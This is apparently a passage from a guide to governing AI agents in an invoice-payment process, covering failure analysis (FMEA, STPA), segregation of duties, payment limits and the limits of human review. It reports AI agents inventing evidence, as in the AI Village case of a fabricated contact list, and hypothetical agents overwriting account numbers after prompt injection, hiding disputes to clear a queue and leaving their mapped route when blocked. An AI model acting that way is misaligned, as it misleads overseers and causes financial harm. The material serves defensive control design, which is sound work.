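Supporting documents need the same suspicion, because an agent can create them. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several developers share a digital workspace. In 2025 an agent running on OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Asked to find it, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly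 told them it did not exist. In the invoice process, a file called "signed delivery note" proves only that someone put it in the folder. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it.

The question about settings also applies to people, since someone who both configures the system and approves its output could loosen a threshold and then approve what gets through. COSO also recommends an expiry date on any rule that suppresses alerts. Otherwise, an exception staff made for one busy month may still be hiding alerts a year later.

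A record is of little use if it doesn't distinguish the agent's actions from those of the staff. Koch and Wellbrock argue that an agent should have its own identity rather than work through a shared account or permanently under an employee's name. They cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68 percent of organizations could not clearly tell human activity from AI agents' activity. If the invoice agent logs in as a clerk and changes the account number, the record will attribute the change to the clerk, and investigators will suspect the clerk first.

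If a control passes the test, the agent's error alone won't disable it, but the control can still fail if the employee forgets to phone.

### Segregation of duties between agents

A company that finds human approval too slow may assign a second agent to approve the first one's work. If both agents are copies of one model, they don't provide the same protection as two people, even though the organization chart appears to show segregation of duties. Dividing a task between two clerks works because they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, and because a dishonest clerk would have to persuade the other to join in. If a model reads a new invoice template as offering no discount, a second copy will probably read it the same way.

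Different models share many of their errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The figure comes from leaderboard tests, so the rate for invoices may differ, but it is a good reason not to treat a second model's agreement as independent confirmation. Models also tend to defer to an answer they have already seen. In another study Reid and colleagues describe, a planning agent passed its work to an executing agent and then to a critic. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

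In Anthropic's Project Vend, an AI agent called Claudius ran a shop. In the second phase, Claudius got new tools and an AI "CEO" to approve its strategies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the CEO approved requests for special deals eight times as often as it rejected them. Direct discounts nevertheless fell by about 80 percent, and the number of giveaways halved. These results are weak evidence of whether the CEO worked as a control, because a high approval rate would be fine if most requests were sensible, and the new tools may account for some of the improvement.

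A second agent can still be useful as an additional check. It should work from the original documents and answer before it sees the first agent's answer, and a model from a different developer is probably better than a copy. Reid and colleagues regard using different models as a real but limited protection, because the error spread in the AI Village even though the agents came from several developers. The second agent should not replace the employees who check bank details and release payments.

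Separate permissions don't guarantee separate duties if one agent can ask another to act for it. Suppose the payment agent can't change supplier addresses, but the agent that maintains supplier records can. The payment agent asks for a change, and the records agent makes it because the request came from inside the company. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues propose checking the authority behind every sensitive action when it happens, and giving each agent in a chain narrower permissions than the one before it. The records agent would then refuse unless an authorized employee had approved the change.

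An agent that routes work can also create conflicts of duty among people. COSO's guidance lists "routing rules that create SoD [segregation of duties] violations" among the risks of AI-driven workflows. Suppose the invoice agent sends each item to whichever authorized employee is free. Maria phones a supplier about new bank details. The next day, the colleague who normally enters such changes is ill, so the agent sends that task to Maria as well. She is authorized to do either task, but doing both for the same supplier violates segregation of duties.

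The agent's choice of approver can also weaken approval without breaking any rule. If the agent routes invoices to whoever responds fastest, most will go to the manager who checks them least closely. COSO recommends simulating routing changes before they go live, requiring several people to approve them, and counting separation-of-duties conflicts as they occur. The accounting system should refuse to assign someone half of a task if they have already done the other half, so that separation of duties does not depend on the agent's routing.

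### Hand-offs and the limits of the company's reach

So far the map has treated the invoice agent as a single system. If the company uses one agent to read invoices and another to match them, the hand-off between them needs its own row. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. Free text is a common cause. If the reading agent writes that "the goods seem to have arrived", the matching agent may treat this as a confirmed delivery. If the hand-off uses a form with a field for the delivery record number, the software can stop the invoice until that field is filled, although the agent can still enter the wrong number.

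Hand-offs to other companies' agents also raise the problem of who can control those agents. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute organized their August 2026 study around this problem. They sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that all the agents share.

| Tier | Example in the invoice process | What the company can do | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
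| Singular governance: one organization governs every agent | The company's own reading and matching agents | Set every permission, log every step, stop any agent | At the vendor's model, which it can influence only by contract |
| Federated governance: several organizations follow agreed rules | A supplier's agent sends invoices through a shared purchasing platform | Control its own agent and negotiate definitions, joint tests and cancellation periods | At the supplier's agent, whose settings and internal logs it can't see |
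| Open environments: no common authority | An unknown sender's agent emails an invoice | Distrust every message and limit what its own agent can do | At its own mailbox |

A company can easily place itself in the wrong tier. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with human suppliers leaves the singular tier as soon as a supplier uses an agent, and the company may never find out. It can ask suppliers to disclose their agents but can't reliably enforce disclosure. Since anyone can write to the invoice mailbox, the company should probably design that part of the process for an open environment, whatever it has agreed with its regular suppliers.

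Much of this has not happened yet. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents with one another. They mention Walmart, where an automated system already negotiates with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. They consulted only a selection of organizations, so others may be further ahead.

Even when two companies agree on which data fields to use, they may define them differently. A supplier's agent may mark goods as "delivered" when they leave its warehouse, while the customer uses the word only after its staff have unpacked and counted them. Each record would be accurate by its company's definition, but the invoice agent would prepare the payment too early. Reid and colleagues recommend defining such terms in the contract. At the example company, the matching program should also use only the warehouse's own delivery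 record.

An action is much harder to undo when it involves a party outside the company. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a procurement agent negotiates for several days with a supplier's agent. Partway through, the procurement agent's owner lowers its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. Staff could cancel an internal order, but because the supplier's agent has already accepted this one, they have to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again immediately before committing would have prevented this.

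The boundary between companies also makes investigations harder. Each company logs its own side of the interaction, and without a shared identity system nobody can reliably match the two logs. The companies can sign their records cryptographically, but a signature shows only that a company vouches for its record, which may still be wrong.

The team should draw this boundary as a line on the map and put its strongest controls at the last steps before it. In the invoice process, those steps are releasing a payment and sending an email. The team should also recheck any control that depends on someone beyond the line. The phone call about bank details relies on an informed person answering at the supplier. If an AI agent answers instead, it may confirm the change based only on the email that the company is trying to verify. The company could agree with its larger suppliers on a named person who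 must confirm every change.

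## Two methods of failure analysis: by step and by interaction

The process map gives the compliance team a long list of things that could go wrong, but no order for dealing with them. It can also miss errors that arise when two parts of the process each work correctly but together produce a wrong payment. Engineers have a method for each problem. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table of the ways each step can fail, with ratings that help the team decide what to fix first. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines the instructions that people and machines give one another and the information those instructions are based on.

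### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA is best known as a method for hardware. NASA adapts it to software by replacing the physical components in a standard hardware procedure with software ones. The most detailed current rules come from the car industry. Suppliers to both European and North American carmakers used to rate the same failures with two sets of tables, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a paper from the German car industry association (VDA). In 2019 the VDA and its US counterpart, the AIAG, published a joint handbook.

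Each row of an FMEA describes one failure:

- The failure mode is the way a step goes wrong, such as the agent attaching an invoice to the wrong order.
- The cause is the reason it goes wrong. One failure mode can have several causes.
- The effect is the harm that follows.
- The existing controls either prevent the failure or detect it.
- Three ratings from 1 to 10 describe its severity, its occurrence (how often the cause arises) and its detection.

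A high rating is always bad. In the training slides of AIAG and VDA (2019), detection ratings range from 1, for controls with a very high ability to detect the failure, to 10, for controls with very little. Course notes from Florida International University (FIU, 2012) recommend a team of five to seven people, who at the example company could come from accounts payable, purchasing, the warehouse, IT and the legal department.

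The carmakers' scales describe effects on factories and drivers, so the company needs its own. It could define the even numbers as follows and use the odd numbers for cases in between:

| Rating | Severity: harm if no control stops the error | Occurrence: expected cases a year | Detection: how often controls find the error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A few minutes of extra work | 0.5 | Nearly always |
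| 4 | A complaint, or a loss of up to $1,000 | 5 | Usually |
| 6 | A loss of up to $20,000 | 50 | About half the time |
| 8 | A loss of up to $50,000, the whole annual tolerance | 500 | Rarely |
| 10 | A loss of several times the tolerance, or a breach of law | 5,000 | Almost never |

On this scale, two points of occurrence stand for a factor of ten. If n is the expected number of cases a year, the rating is

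O = 4 + 2 × log₁₀(n/5)

Counting cases per year, rather than per invoice, lets the team compare errors on 50,000 invoices with errors on 500 changes of bank details.

The team can now fill in four rows from the process map. The ratings are assumptions for the example.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing controls | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent guesses an unreadable order number | A poor scan blocks its task | Staff correct the record and pay late | The system rejects numbers that don't belong to the supplier | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
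| The agent attaches an invoice to the wrong order | The right order is closed | The company pays $18,400 twice | The matching program, then a manager who sees the original documents | 6 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| The agent overwrites a supplier's account number | Hostile text in an attachment, and a forgotten import tool that accepts the agent's credentials | Two payments of $50,000 reach a fraudster before the supplier complains | Permission limits, and a daily comparison of changed numbers with recorded calls | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
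| The agent submits a disputed invoice and leaves out the dispute | It tries to clear its queue | The company pays for faulty goods | The release screen shows open disputes | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |

Every failure mode here is an unauthorized action by the agent, and the team assumes each will eventually happen. A prompt that forbids an action may justify a slightly lower occurrence rating, but not the lowest one. On the company's scale, a reduction of about four fifths, the larger of the two that OpenAI measured for its confirmation policy, lowers the rating by about 1.4 points.

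The detection rating should likewise ignore anything the agent reports about itself. If the only way to discover a guessed order number is for the agent to mention it, the rating should be close to 10.

### The risk priority number and its replacement

The last column of the table is the risk priority number (RPN), the traditional way to rank the rows. The team multiplies the three ratings and starts with the highest product:

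RPN = S × O × D

The result ranges from 1 to 1,000. In the example, the invoice attached to the wrong order ranks first, with 144. The guessed order number and the overwritten account number tie at 90.

That tie makes no sense for the company. If each guessed order number costs $100 in staff time, fifty cases a year would cost $5,000. A $100,000 fraud that happens on average once every two years has an expected cost of $50,000 a year, ten times as much, and a single case would be twice the annual loss tolerance. The detection ratings are equal, so they don't explain the tie.

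The trouble comes from multiplying ranks as if they were quantities. When the occurrence rating rises from 4 to 6, cases increase tenfold, but the RPN rises by only half. A good detection rating can also offset a deadly effect in the score. Quality Digest (2020) gives the example of two failure modes, rated 10, 8, 3 and 3, 8, 10, that both score 240, although the first can kill a customer and the second can only cause a minor annoyance.

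Carmakers had worked around this for years. Under the earlier approach, a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the RPN, as Quality Digest explains. The fourth edition of AIAG's manual (2008) suggested that users not rely on the RPN as their primary measure of risk. The joint handbook then replaced the RPN with action priority, as AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* page confirms. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, also introduced action priority.

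With action priority, the team looks up its three ratings in a table to find a high, medium or low priority. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must either recommend an action or document why the current controls are acceptable, according to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from the software vendor Relyence.

The invoice company could use a shorter version with three rules of its own:

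- Severity of 9 or 10 is high priority, whatever the other ratings.
- Severity from 5 to 8 is medium, or high if occurrence is at least 6 and detection at least 7.
- Severity from 1 to 4 is low, or medium if occurrence is at least 7.

The overwritten account number is now the only high-priority row. The wrong order and the disputed invoice are medium, and the guessed order number is low.

Severity should come first because the company knows much more about it than about occurrence. The bank rejects any payment above $50,000, and the company's records show how many payments a supplier usually receives in a month, so the team can work out how much an overwritten account number could cost. Nobody knows whether the agent will overwrite one once in ten years or five times in one year. On the company's scale, the first rate gets an occurrence rating of about 0.6, which the team rounds up to 1,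 and the second gets a 4. Across that range, the RPN would run from 45 to 180 and the row could rank anywhere from last to first, but its priority under the new rules would stay the same.

Putting severity first works less well in a process where nearly every error involves large payments, because most rows will be high priority and the table will no longer rank them. The team can then use occurrence and detection to order the rows within that group. This relies less on those uncertain scores than using them to decide whether a row matters at all.

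### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Every row of the FMEA starts with something going wrong at one step, but some accidents don't start that way. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when drivers in Washington State could not get their rental cars off the ferries. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as every parked car does on a ferry. The devices, cars and ferries all worked as their makers intended, yet the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

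Leveson and Thomas developed STPA for accidents of this kind as well as for ordinary failures. The method has four steps:

1. The team names the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.
2. It draws the control structure, which shows who can give instructions to whom and what information comes back.
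3. It looks for unsafe control actions, which are instructions that create a hazard in a particular situation.
4. It works out loss scenarios, the reasons why someone might give an unsafe instruction or why a correct one might not take effect.

Hazards have to be states the company can do something about, such as a false account number staying on file, rather than things it can't prevent, such as fraudsters writing letters.

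One heading in the handbook reads "A control structure does not assume obedience". A line from a manager to a pilot, or to an AI agent, means only that the manager can send an instruction. The team examines later whether the recipient follows it. STPA is therefore well suited to controls that allow for disobedience, although Leveson and Thomas wrote the handbook before companies had AI agents like today's.

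### The instruction "release payment"

For the invoice process, the losses could be that the company loses money, the company breaks the law, or a supplier stops delivering. Two hazards can lead to these losses. The first is paying money the company doesn't owe or paying into the wrong account, and the second is leaving a correct invoice unpaid after the due date.

A simple control structure has four levels:

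| Who gives the instruction | Instruction | Who or what receives it | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of accounts payable | Suspend or resume work | The AI agent | Blocked attempts and reported errors |
| The AI agent | Prepare payment | The payment system | Whether the draft is in the queue |
| The employee who releases payments | Release payment | The payment system | The draft with its invoice, order and delivery record |
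| The payment system | Send money | The bank | Confirmation, which for late releases comes the next working day |

The team then takes one instruction at a time and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas regard these four as complete. For "release payment", the results might be:

| Kind | Unsafe instruction | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The employee does not release a correct payment on its due date | The agent has put the invoice among the exceptions, and her screen shows only drafts |
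| Wrongly given | She releases a payment for an invoice that a colleague has already released | The first payment is not yet in the ledger |
| Badly timed | She releases the first payment to a new account before the three-day hold ends | The supplier threatens to stop deliveries, and the system lets her override the hold |
| Wrong duration | A standing release for monthly rent continues after the lease has ended | Nobody tells accounts payable that the lease is over |

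The last kind applies only to instructions that continue over time. A single release happens at one moment, so the team would normally mark that cell as not applicable. It applies here because the company also lets staff set up standing releases.

The second row contains a hazard that the FMEA missed. Suppose an employee releases an $18,000 payment on Thursday after the bank's cut-off time. The accounting system won't record the payment until the bank confirms it, around noon on Friday. On Friday morning the supplier emails a reminder with a copy of the invoice. The agent checks the ledger, finds the invoice unpaid, and prepares a payment. The matching program passes it because the order is still open, the amount is right and the goods have arrived. A manager sees the original documents and approves. Another employee releases the payment at eleven, an hour before the bank confirms the first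 one, so the invoice is paid twice.

Every part of the process worked as designed. The agent acted within its authority, since the ledger showed the full value of the order as unpaid. The two payments of $18,000 were within the bank's limit. Even the recording delay was deliberate, because the company wanted to keep payments that the bank might reject out of its ledger. Both approvals were correct according to the information on the screen, which was a few hours out of date.

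An experienced team could have added this case to the FMEA, but because each FMEA row begins with a failure, the team would have had to treat a correct ledger entry as one. With STPA, the team finds the case by asking when a release would be wrong and what the employee would need to know to avoid it.

The team then turns the unsafe instruction into a requirement that nobody may release a payment for an invoice while an earlier release awaits confirmation. The payment system can enforce this by marking the invoice as pending when a payment is released and refusing a second draft.

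Some scenarios begin with the right decision, such as an employee rejecting a payment draft because the goods are faulty. If the rejection only removes that draft from the queue and the ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid, the agent may prepare the payment again the next day. A colleague who doesn't know about the faulty goods may then release it.

Leveson and Thomas warn against removing an unsafe instruction from the analysis because another control should catch it. STPA is a worst-case method, so the team keeps the double-payment scenario and decides what to do about it, even though the monthly reconciliation would find the error and an honest supplier would return the money.

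### The dispute over step-by-step methods

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed STPA, however, and the only source they mention for these comparisons is a set of presentations at STPA workshops at MIT.

Researchers who study advanced AI have reached a related conclusion about the older methods. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyzed an imaginary AI developer that lets a coding agent work on its own software. By loss of control they mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They considered FMEA and four other established techniques, and set all of them aside:

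- Fault trees trace an accident back to the failures that could have caused it, event trees follow a first event forward to its possible outcomes, and bow-tie diagrams show the causes of an event on one side and its consequences on the other. Carlucci and colleagues object that all three assume the failure of individual parts and a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.
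- HAZOP (hazard and operability study) takes each point in a process and considers deviations from its intended operation. Their objection is that it assumes well-defined points with a clear purpose, and no adversary.
- FMEA lists the failures of individual components, so they consider it less suited to risks that come from interactions.

Much of this does not apply to paying invoices. The process has eight known steps, each with a written purpose. A wrong payment has a clear triggering event, because the money leaves at a recorded time after someone releases it. An invoice agent that can only read documents and prepare drafts also has far fewer ways to cause harm than a coding agent that can change the developer's infrastructure. Most invoice failures can be adequately described as a single failure at a single step.

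The objection about interactions does apply, as the double payment shows, and the objection about adversaries applies at least in part. The team can list a forged letter as a cause in an FMEA row, but a fraudster who learns about the phone call will try something that isn't in the table. The agent can also leave the mapped route when something blocks it, as in the tests by Jha and colleagues. The eight steps are well defined only while the agent's access confines it to them.

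Carlucci and colleagues' main example of an unsafe instruction is an order to stop the AI system that comes too late. The decision procedure may be slow, or the warning may wait in a queue. The invoice company has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the head of accounts payable suspends the agent at noon because it has misread a template, up to 100 drafts from that morning may still be waiting. The suspension stops new drafts, but employees can still release the old ones all afternoon. The suspension should therefore also freeze every unreleased draft.

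Other dangers develop too slowly for FMEA or STPA to reveal easily. Carlucci and colleagues looked for these with a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variation in several activities can add up to an accident. In one pattern, staff loosen several controls for the same reasons. At the invoice company, a backlog could lead IT to grant the agent a temporary permission, managers to approve faster, and the team to switch off an alert that never finds anything. Each decision is sensible, but together they remove controls meant to back each other up.

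In another of their patterns, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the work tends to confirm what the agent says it did, even if she is careful and has plenty of time. The company had planned to show the agent's summary next to the original documents on the approval screen. It would probably be better to show the documents first, and the summary only after the manager has recorded her own view of the amount and order number.

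These findings are plausible but unconfirmed. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and acknowledge that only operational data could show whether the patterns occur in practice. Different analysts might also draw a different control structure and find other hazards. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings because they had no figures on frequency or consequences. A company with limited time has to rank them, which is a reason to keep FMEA.

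Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues had already applied STPA to the same subject in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025). Their table of prompts connects features of AI, such as speed or the ability to deceive, with the ways a control loop can break down. One prompt concerns managers who know they should switch off an AI system but won't, because the organization depends on it. The head of accounts payable could easily be in this position once the clerks who used to process 200 invoices a day have other jobs. To prevent this, the company can keep enough trained staff to pay its most urgent invoices by hand.

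Barrett and colleagues tested the table on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags possible bomb threats. They found the table straightforward to use, and many of its rows applied. This is evidence that an analyst can work with the table, but they didn't test whether it finds more hazards than another method would. They also point out that no technique guarantees a complete list. They covered only the simplest arrangement, in which people supervise a process that contains an AI system, and left out groups of agents and human controllers who use AI to help them decide. A manager who approves payments with the help of an agent's summary is one such controller.

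STPA has a record outside machinery. MIT's publication list includes a September 2025 report on health information technology at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its analysts, among them Leveson and Thomas, found seven recurring weaknesses, including delayed or unused feedback and clinical rules that nobody was responsible for. Auditors of accounts departments would recognize both. The list also includes a 2024 evaluation in which experts from several aviation authorities and NASA tried STPA on real systems and identified benefits and limitations.

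### When the ratings are guesses

The occurrence scores in the FMEA are largely guesses, and putting them in a table makes them look like measurements. Published tests don't provide a rate for the company's agent, and a team that writes "4" in a cell may soon forget that it had no evidence for the number.

The team can reduce this problem by writing ranges and recording where each one came from. For the invoice attached to the wrong order, it might enter:

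| Rating | Range | Source | When to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 6 | Amounts on last year's invoices | The bank's limit or the typical invoice changes |
| Occurrence | 4–6 | An assumption of 5 to 50 cases a year | After each known case, and after every model change |
| Detection | 5–7 | Two managers' estimates | After a test with deliberately wrong drafts |

With these ranges, the RPN could be anywhere from 120 to 252. The action priority is medium unless occurrence is 6 and detection is 7, which makes it high. The team could next test how many wrong drafts the managers notice. This could rule out the high priority and would take much less time than estimating how often the agent errs. If a row's priority is the same across the whole range, the team doesn't need a better estimate to decide how urgent the row is.

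The team then uses records from daily operation to narrow the range. Suppose staff find 12 wrongly attached invoices in the first six months, or 24 a year. The formula gives an occurrence rating of about 5.4. If the checks find only half the cases, the true number is 48 a year and the rating is close to 6. The team would change its range from 4–6 to 5–6 and note both the count and the assumption about missed cases.

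Much of that evidence no longer applies when the model changes. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an upgrade can change an agent's behavior overnight, while the monitoring is still adjusted to the old model. After a vendor's update, the team should go back to the wide range for occurrence until it has new records. It should also review any detection rating that depends on what the agent writes. The severity ratings can stay, because the update doesn't change the bank's limit.

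The table should keep the original ratings next to the revised ones, as AIAG and VDA recommend, so that anyone can see whether a new control made a difference. Planned improvements do not change the ratings. The errata to AIAG and VDA's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020) state that if the team takes no action, the risk and its priority stay the same. If IT has promised to remove the forgotten import tool, the occurrence rating for overwritten account numbers should not fall until someone has checked that the tool is gone.

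### Choosing a method

A workable rule is to use FMEA for every step where a single failure explains the harm, and to add STPA for any instruction that the company can't easily reverse and that depends on information from someone else.

| Process | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads invoices and fills in fields | FMEA | Errors arise at one step, and there are many to rank |
| The agent sorts mail or drafts reminders for staff to send | A short FMEA with severity ratings only | Staff can correct mistakes cheaply |
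| Several agents pass work to each other, or deal with agents at other companies | STPA first | Most of the risk lies in hand-offs, timing and missing feedback |
| The company releases payments or changes bank details | Both | The harm is large, hard to undo, and can occur without a failure |

If the company uses both methods, it should probably begin with FMEA, because the process map already contains most of the material FMEA needs. The team can then apply STPA to a few instructions. For the invoice process, "release payment", "change account number" and "suspend the agent" would be enough to start with. Neither method gives the probability that several controls will fail together, which requires a separate calculation.

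The STPA results should go back into the FMEA table, where each one gets a priority and a person responsible. The double payment would have a severity of 6. If the team expects about five cases a year and thinks its current controls would rarely detect one before the money leaves, occurrence is rated 4 and detection 8, and the priority is medium. But marking an invoice as pending is a small change to the payment system, so the company has little reason to finish all the high-priority items first.

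## Combining limits, approvals, reconciliation and recovery

Once the company has ranked the ways its invoice process can fail, it has to choose controls for them. Seven kinds are available, and none is enough by itself.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Actions the agent has no need to take, such as editing account numbers | Misuse of the access it does need | Time to set up and review permissions |
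| Limits on amount and volume | Large or rapid losses | Single wrong payments below the limit | Blocked payments on busy days |
| Delays before irreversible steps | Harm that someone notices in time | Errors that nobody looks for | Late payments |
| Human approval | Errors that show in the documents | Errors that look normal or that a tired reviewer overlooks | Minutes of attention per item |
| Reconciliation with outside records | Repetition of an error, once staff have found it | Errors that appear in both records | Staff time for every difference |
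| Reversal | Part of the loss, after detection | Money that has moved on, and leaked data | Preparation, and friction with suppliers |
| Shutdown with a manual fallback | Further actions by the agent | Actions it has already completed | Trained staff in reserve |

### Narrow credentials and single-use authority

Narrow credentials should usually come first because, once the company has set them up, they work without anyone's attention. Their drawback, besides the setup work, is that they can hide problems from the agent. For example, an agent that can open only the records for the invoice it is processing can't detect that two suppliers share a bank account, so an ordinary program has to look for such cases.

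An agent that prepares payments still needs permission to prepare them, and it can misuse that permission. In August 2026 Gong and colleagues proposed separating a financial agent's reasoning from its authority to execute. In their design, the agent never holds a general permission to pay:

1. The agent fills in a structured request with the amount, the recipient, the purpose and the payment route. The request permits nothing by itself.
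2. A separate program compares the request with the agent's written mandate, the current policy and any approval that a person has to give.
3. If everything matches, the program issues an authorization for exactly that payment, with an expiry time. Otherwise it records why it refused.
4. The payment system checks the authorization again just before it sends the money, and marks it as used.

The agent's own explanation stays on file for investigators, but it has no influence on the decision.

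In the simulated attacks described earlier, checks inside the agent's own software caught excessive amounts and missing approvals. They missed changes made after the check, such as a different recipient, and repeat uses of the same approval. The separate program blocked all of these. It also kept four transactions open because the service was never delivered, while the other set-ups marked them as complete.

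The simulations covered treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Gong and colleagues did not test theft of the keys used to sign authorizations, collusion between employees, or the manual process used when the program is unavailable. The program would also reliably enforce a badly chosen rule.

### Limits on amount and volume

Suppose a misread template makes every payment wrong, and employees release the payments without noticing. If each payment is $10,000 and the company needs four hours to detect the problem, the loss is:

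25 payments an hour × $10,000 × 4 hours = $1,000,000

If the bank enforces a daily cap of $100,000, it rejects the eleventh payment, about 24 minutes after the problem began. The advantage of the cap grows with the time to detection:

| Time to detection | Loss without a cap | Loss with a daily cap of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Four working hours | $1 million | $100,000 |
| One working day | $2 million | $100,000 |
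| Two working days | $4 million | $200,000 |

The cap also limits losses when nobody knows the model's error rate. Without a cap, the expected loss in those four hours is p × $1 million, where p is the share of payments that are wrong. That is $100 if p is 1 in 10,000, and $1 million if a template error affects every payment. With the cap, the loss in one day is at most $100,000, whatever p is.

This guarantee holds only if the agent cannot raise the cap and payments by every route count toward it. The US market access rule imposes similar conditions on brokers. Gong and colleagues suggest that a large increase in an agent's limits should need more approvers than usual and take effect only after a delay, which would give someone time to object.

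The cap also has to fit the company's ordinary business. A daily cap of $100,000 will rarely interfere if normal payments total $80,000 a day, but if they total $2 million, the bank would block payments to legitimate suppliers every morning. In that case, the company could set a high overall cap and a much lower one for accounts less than three months old, where a wrong payment is more likely to be fraud.

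A limit on the number of payments can catch errors that the daily cap of $100,000 misses. An agent that repeats a $40 payment a thousand times would stay within the cap but exceed a limit of 40 payments an hour. The drawback is that staff want to raise the limit when a backlog arrives at the end of the month. Neither limit stops a single wrong payment of $9,000.

### Delays before irreversible steps

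A delay stops a wrong payment only if someone uses the time to catch it. The three-day hold on first payments to new accounts, for example, gives the supplier's previous contact time to object. If one in ten of the 500 yearly changes came with an invoice due within those three days, 50 payments a year would be late. The company could avoid most of these late payments by preparing payments earlier, since many invoices arrive weeks before they are due.

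Collecting the day's payments and sending them together at four o'clock would be better than holding every payment for three days. Before four, an employee looks at the total, the largest amounts and any recipient the company has not paid before. Canceling a payment then takes a few seconds, whereas recovering it the next day depends on another bank. With a three-day hold, about 600 payments would be waiting at any time, and staff would have no reason to look at most of them.

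### How often reviewers miss errors

Many companies rely mainly on people to catch an agent's errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74 percent depended primarily on human evaluation. Recent experiments suggest that reviewers miss a large share of errors.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of supplier invoices. The agent then asked to send a file to the correct recipient under an ordinary-looking name, but the file contained the individual invoice rows.

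The volunteers worked with one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

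Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the adjusted difference between the last two screens runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and rejected about 14 percent of the legitimate ones. At the invoice company, the same rejection rate would mean 28 needless rejections a day.

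Real approvers would probably reject fewer legitimate payments, because they would not expect half of all payments to be wrong. They might also miss more of the wrong ones, because a manager who sees one unauthorized payment in 10,000 has little reason to examine each payment closely.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a reviewer has missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden error. The participants failed to resolve 43 of 71 errors, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on the others. The time an approver spends on a review may therefore be a better sign of whether she missed something than how sure she says she is.

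A visible failure did not make the participants more careful for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors immediately after a task that had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference between tasks before and after a visible failure. Still, the company should not expect a warning email after an incident to keep its approvers alert for months.

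Reviewers also tend to believe an agent's own record. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 people each. In one, a participant accepted an agent's log that listed three items in an online shopping cart, although the cart held only two. In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate. People who missed an error were also more confident with the new display than with the old one.

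The exact percentages may not carry over to accounts departments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. An experienced manager who knows her suppliers may do better than an unpaid volunteer. But until the company has measurements of its own, it should probably assume that approvers miss at least a quarter of the errors that reach them.

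### Volume, habit and the number of questions

Approvers can examine only so many payments in a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. A manager who has two hours a day and needs three minutes per invoice can properly review 40 a day. If she has to approve all 200, she has 36 seconds for each, which is about how long the volunteers took with the two most informative screens.

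As volume rises, more errors get through even if reviewers stay equally careful. If V is the number of items reviewed, p is the share with an error, and d is the share of errors that reviewers detect, then V × p × (1 − d) errors get through. Doubling the volume doubles that number. The company sees only the V × p × d errors that reviewers catch, so it may mistake a rising count of caught errors for success while the number of missed errors rises too.

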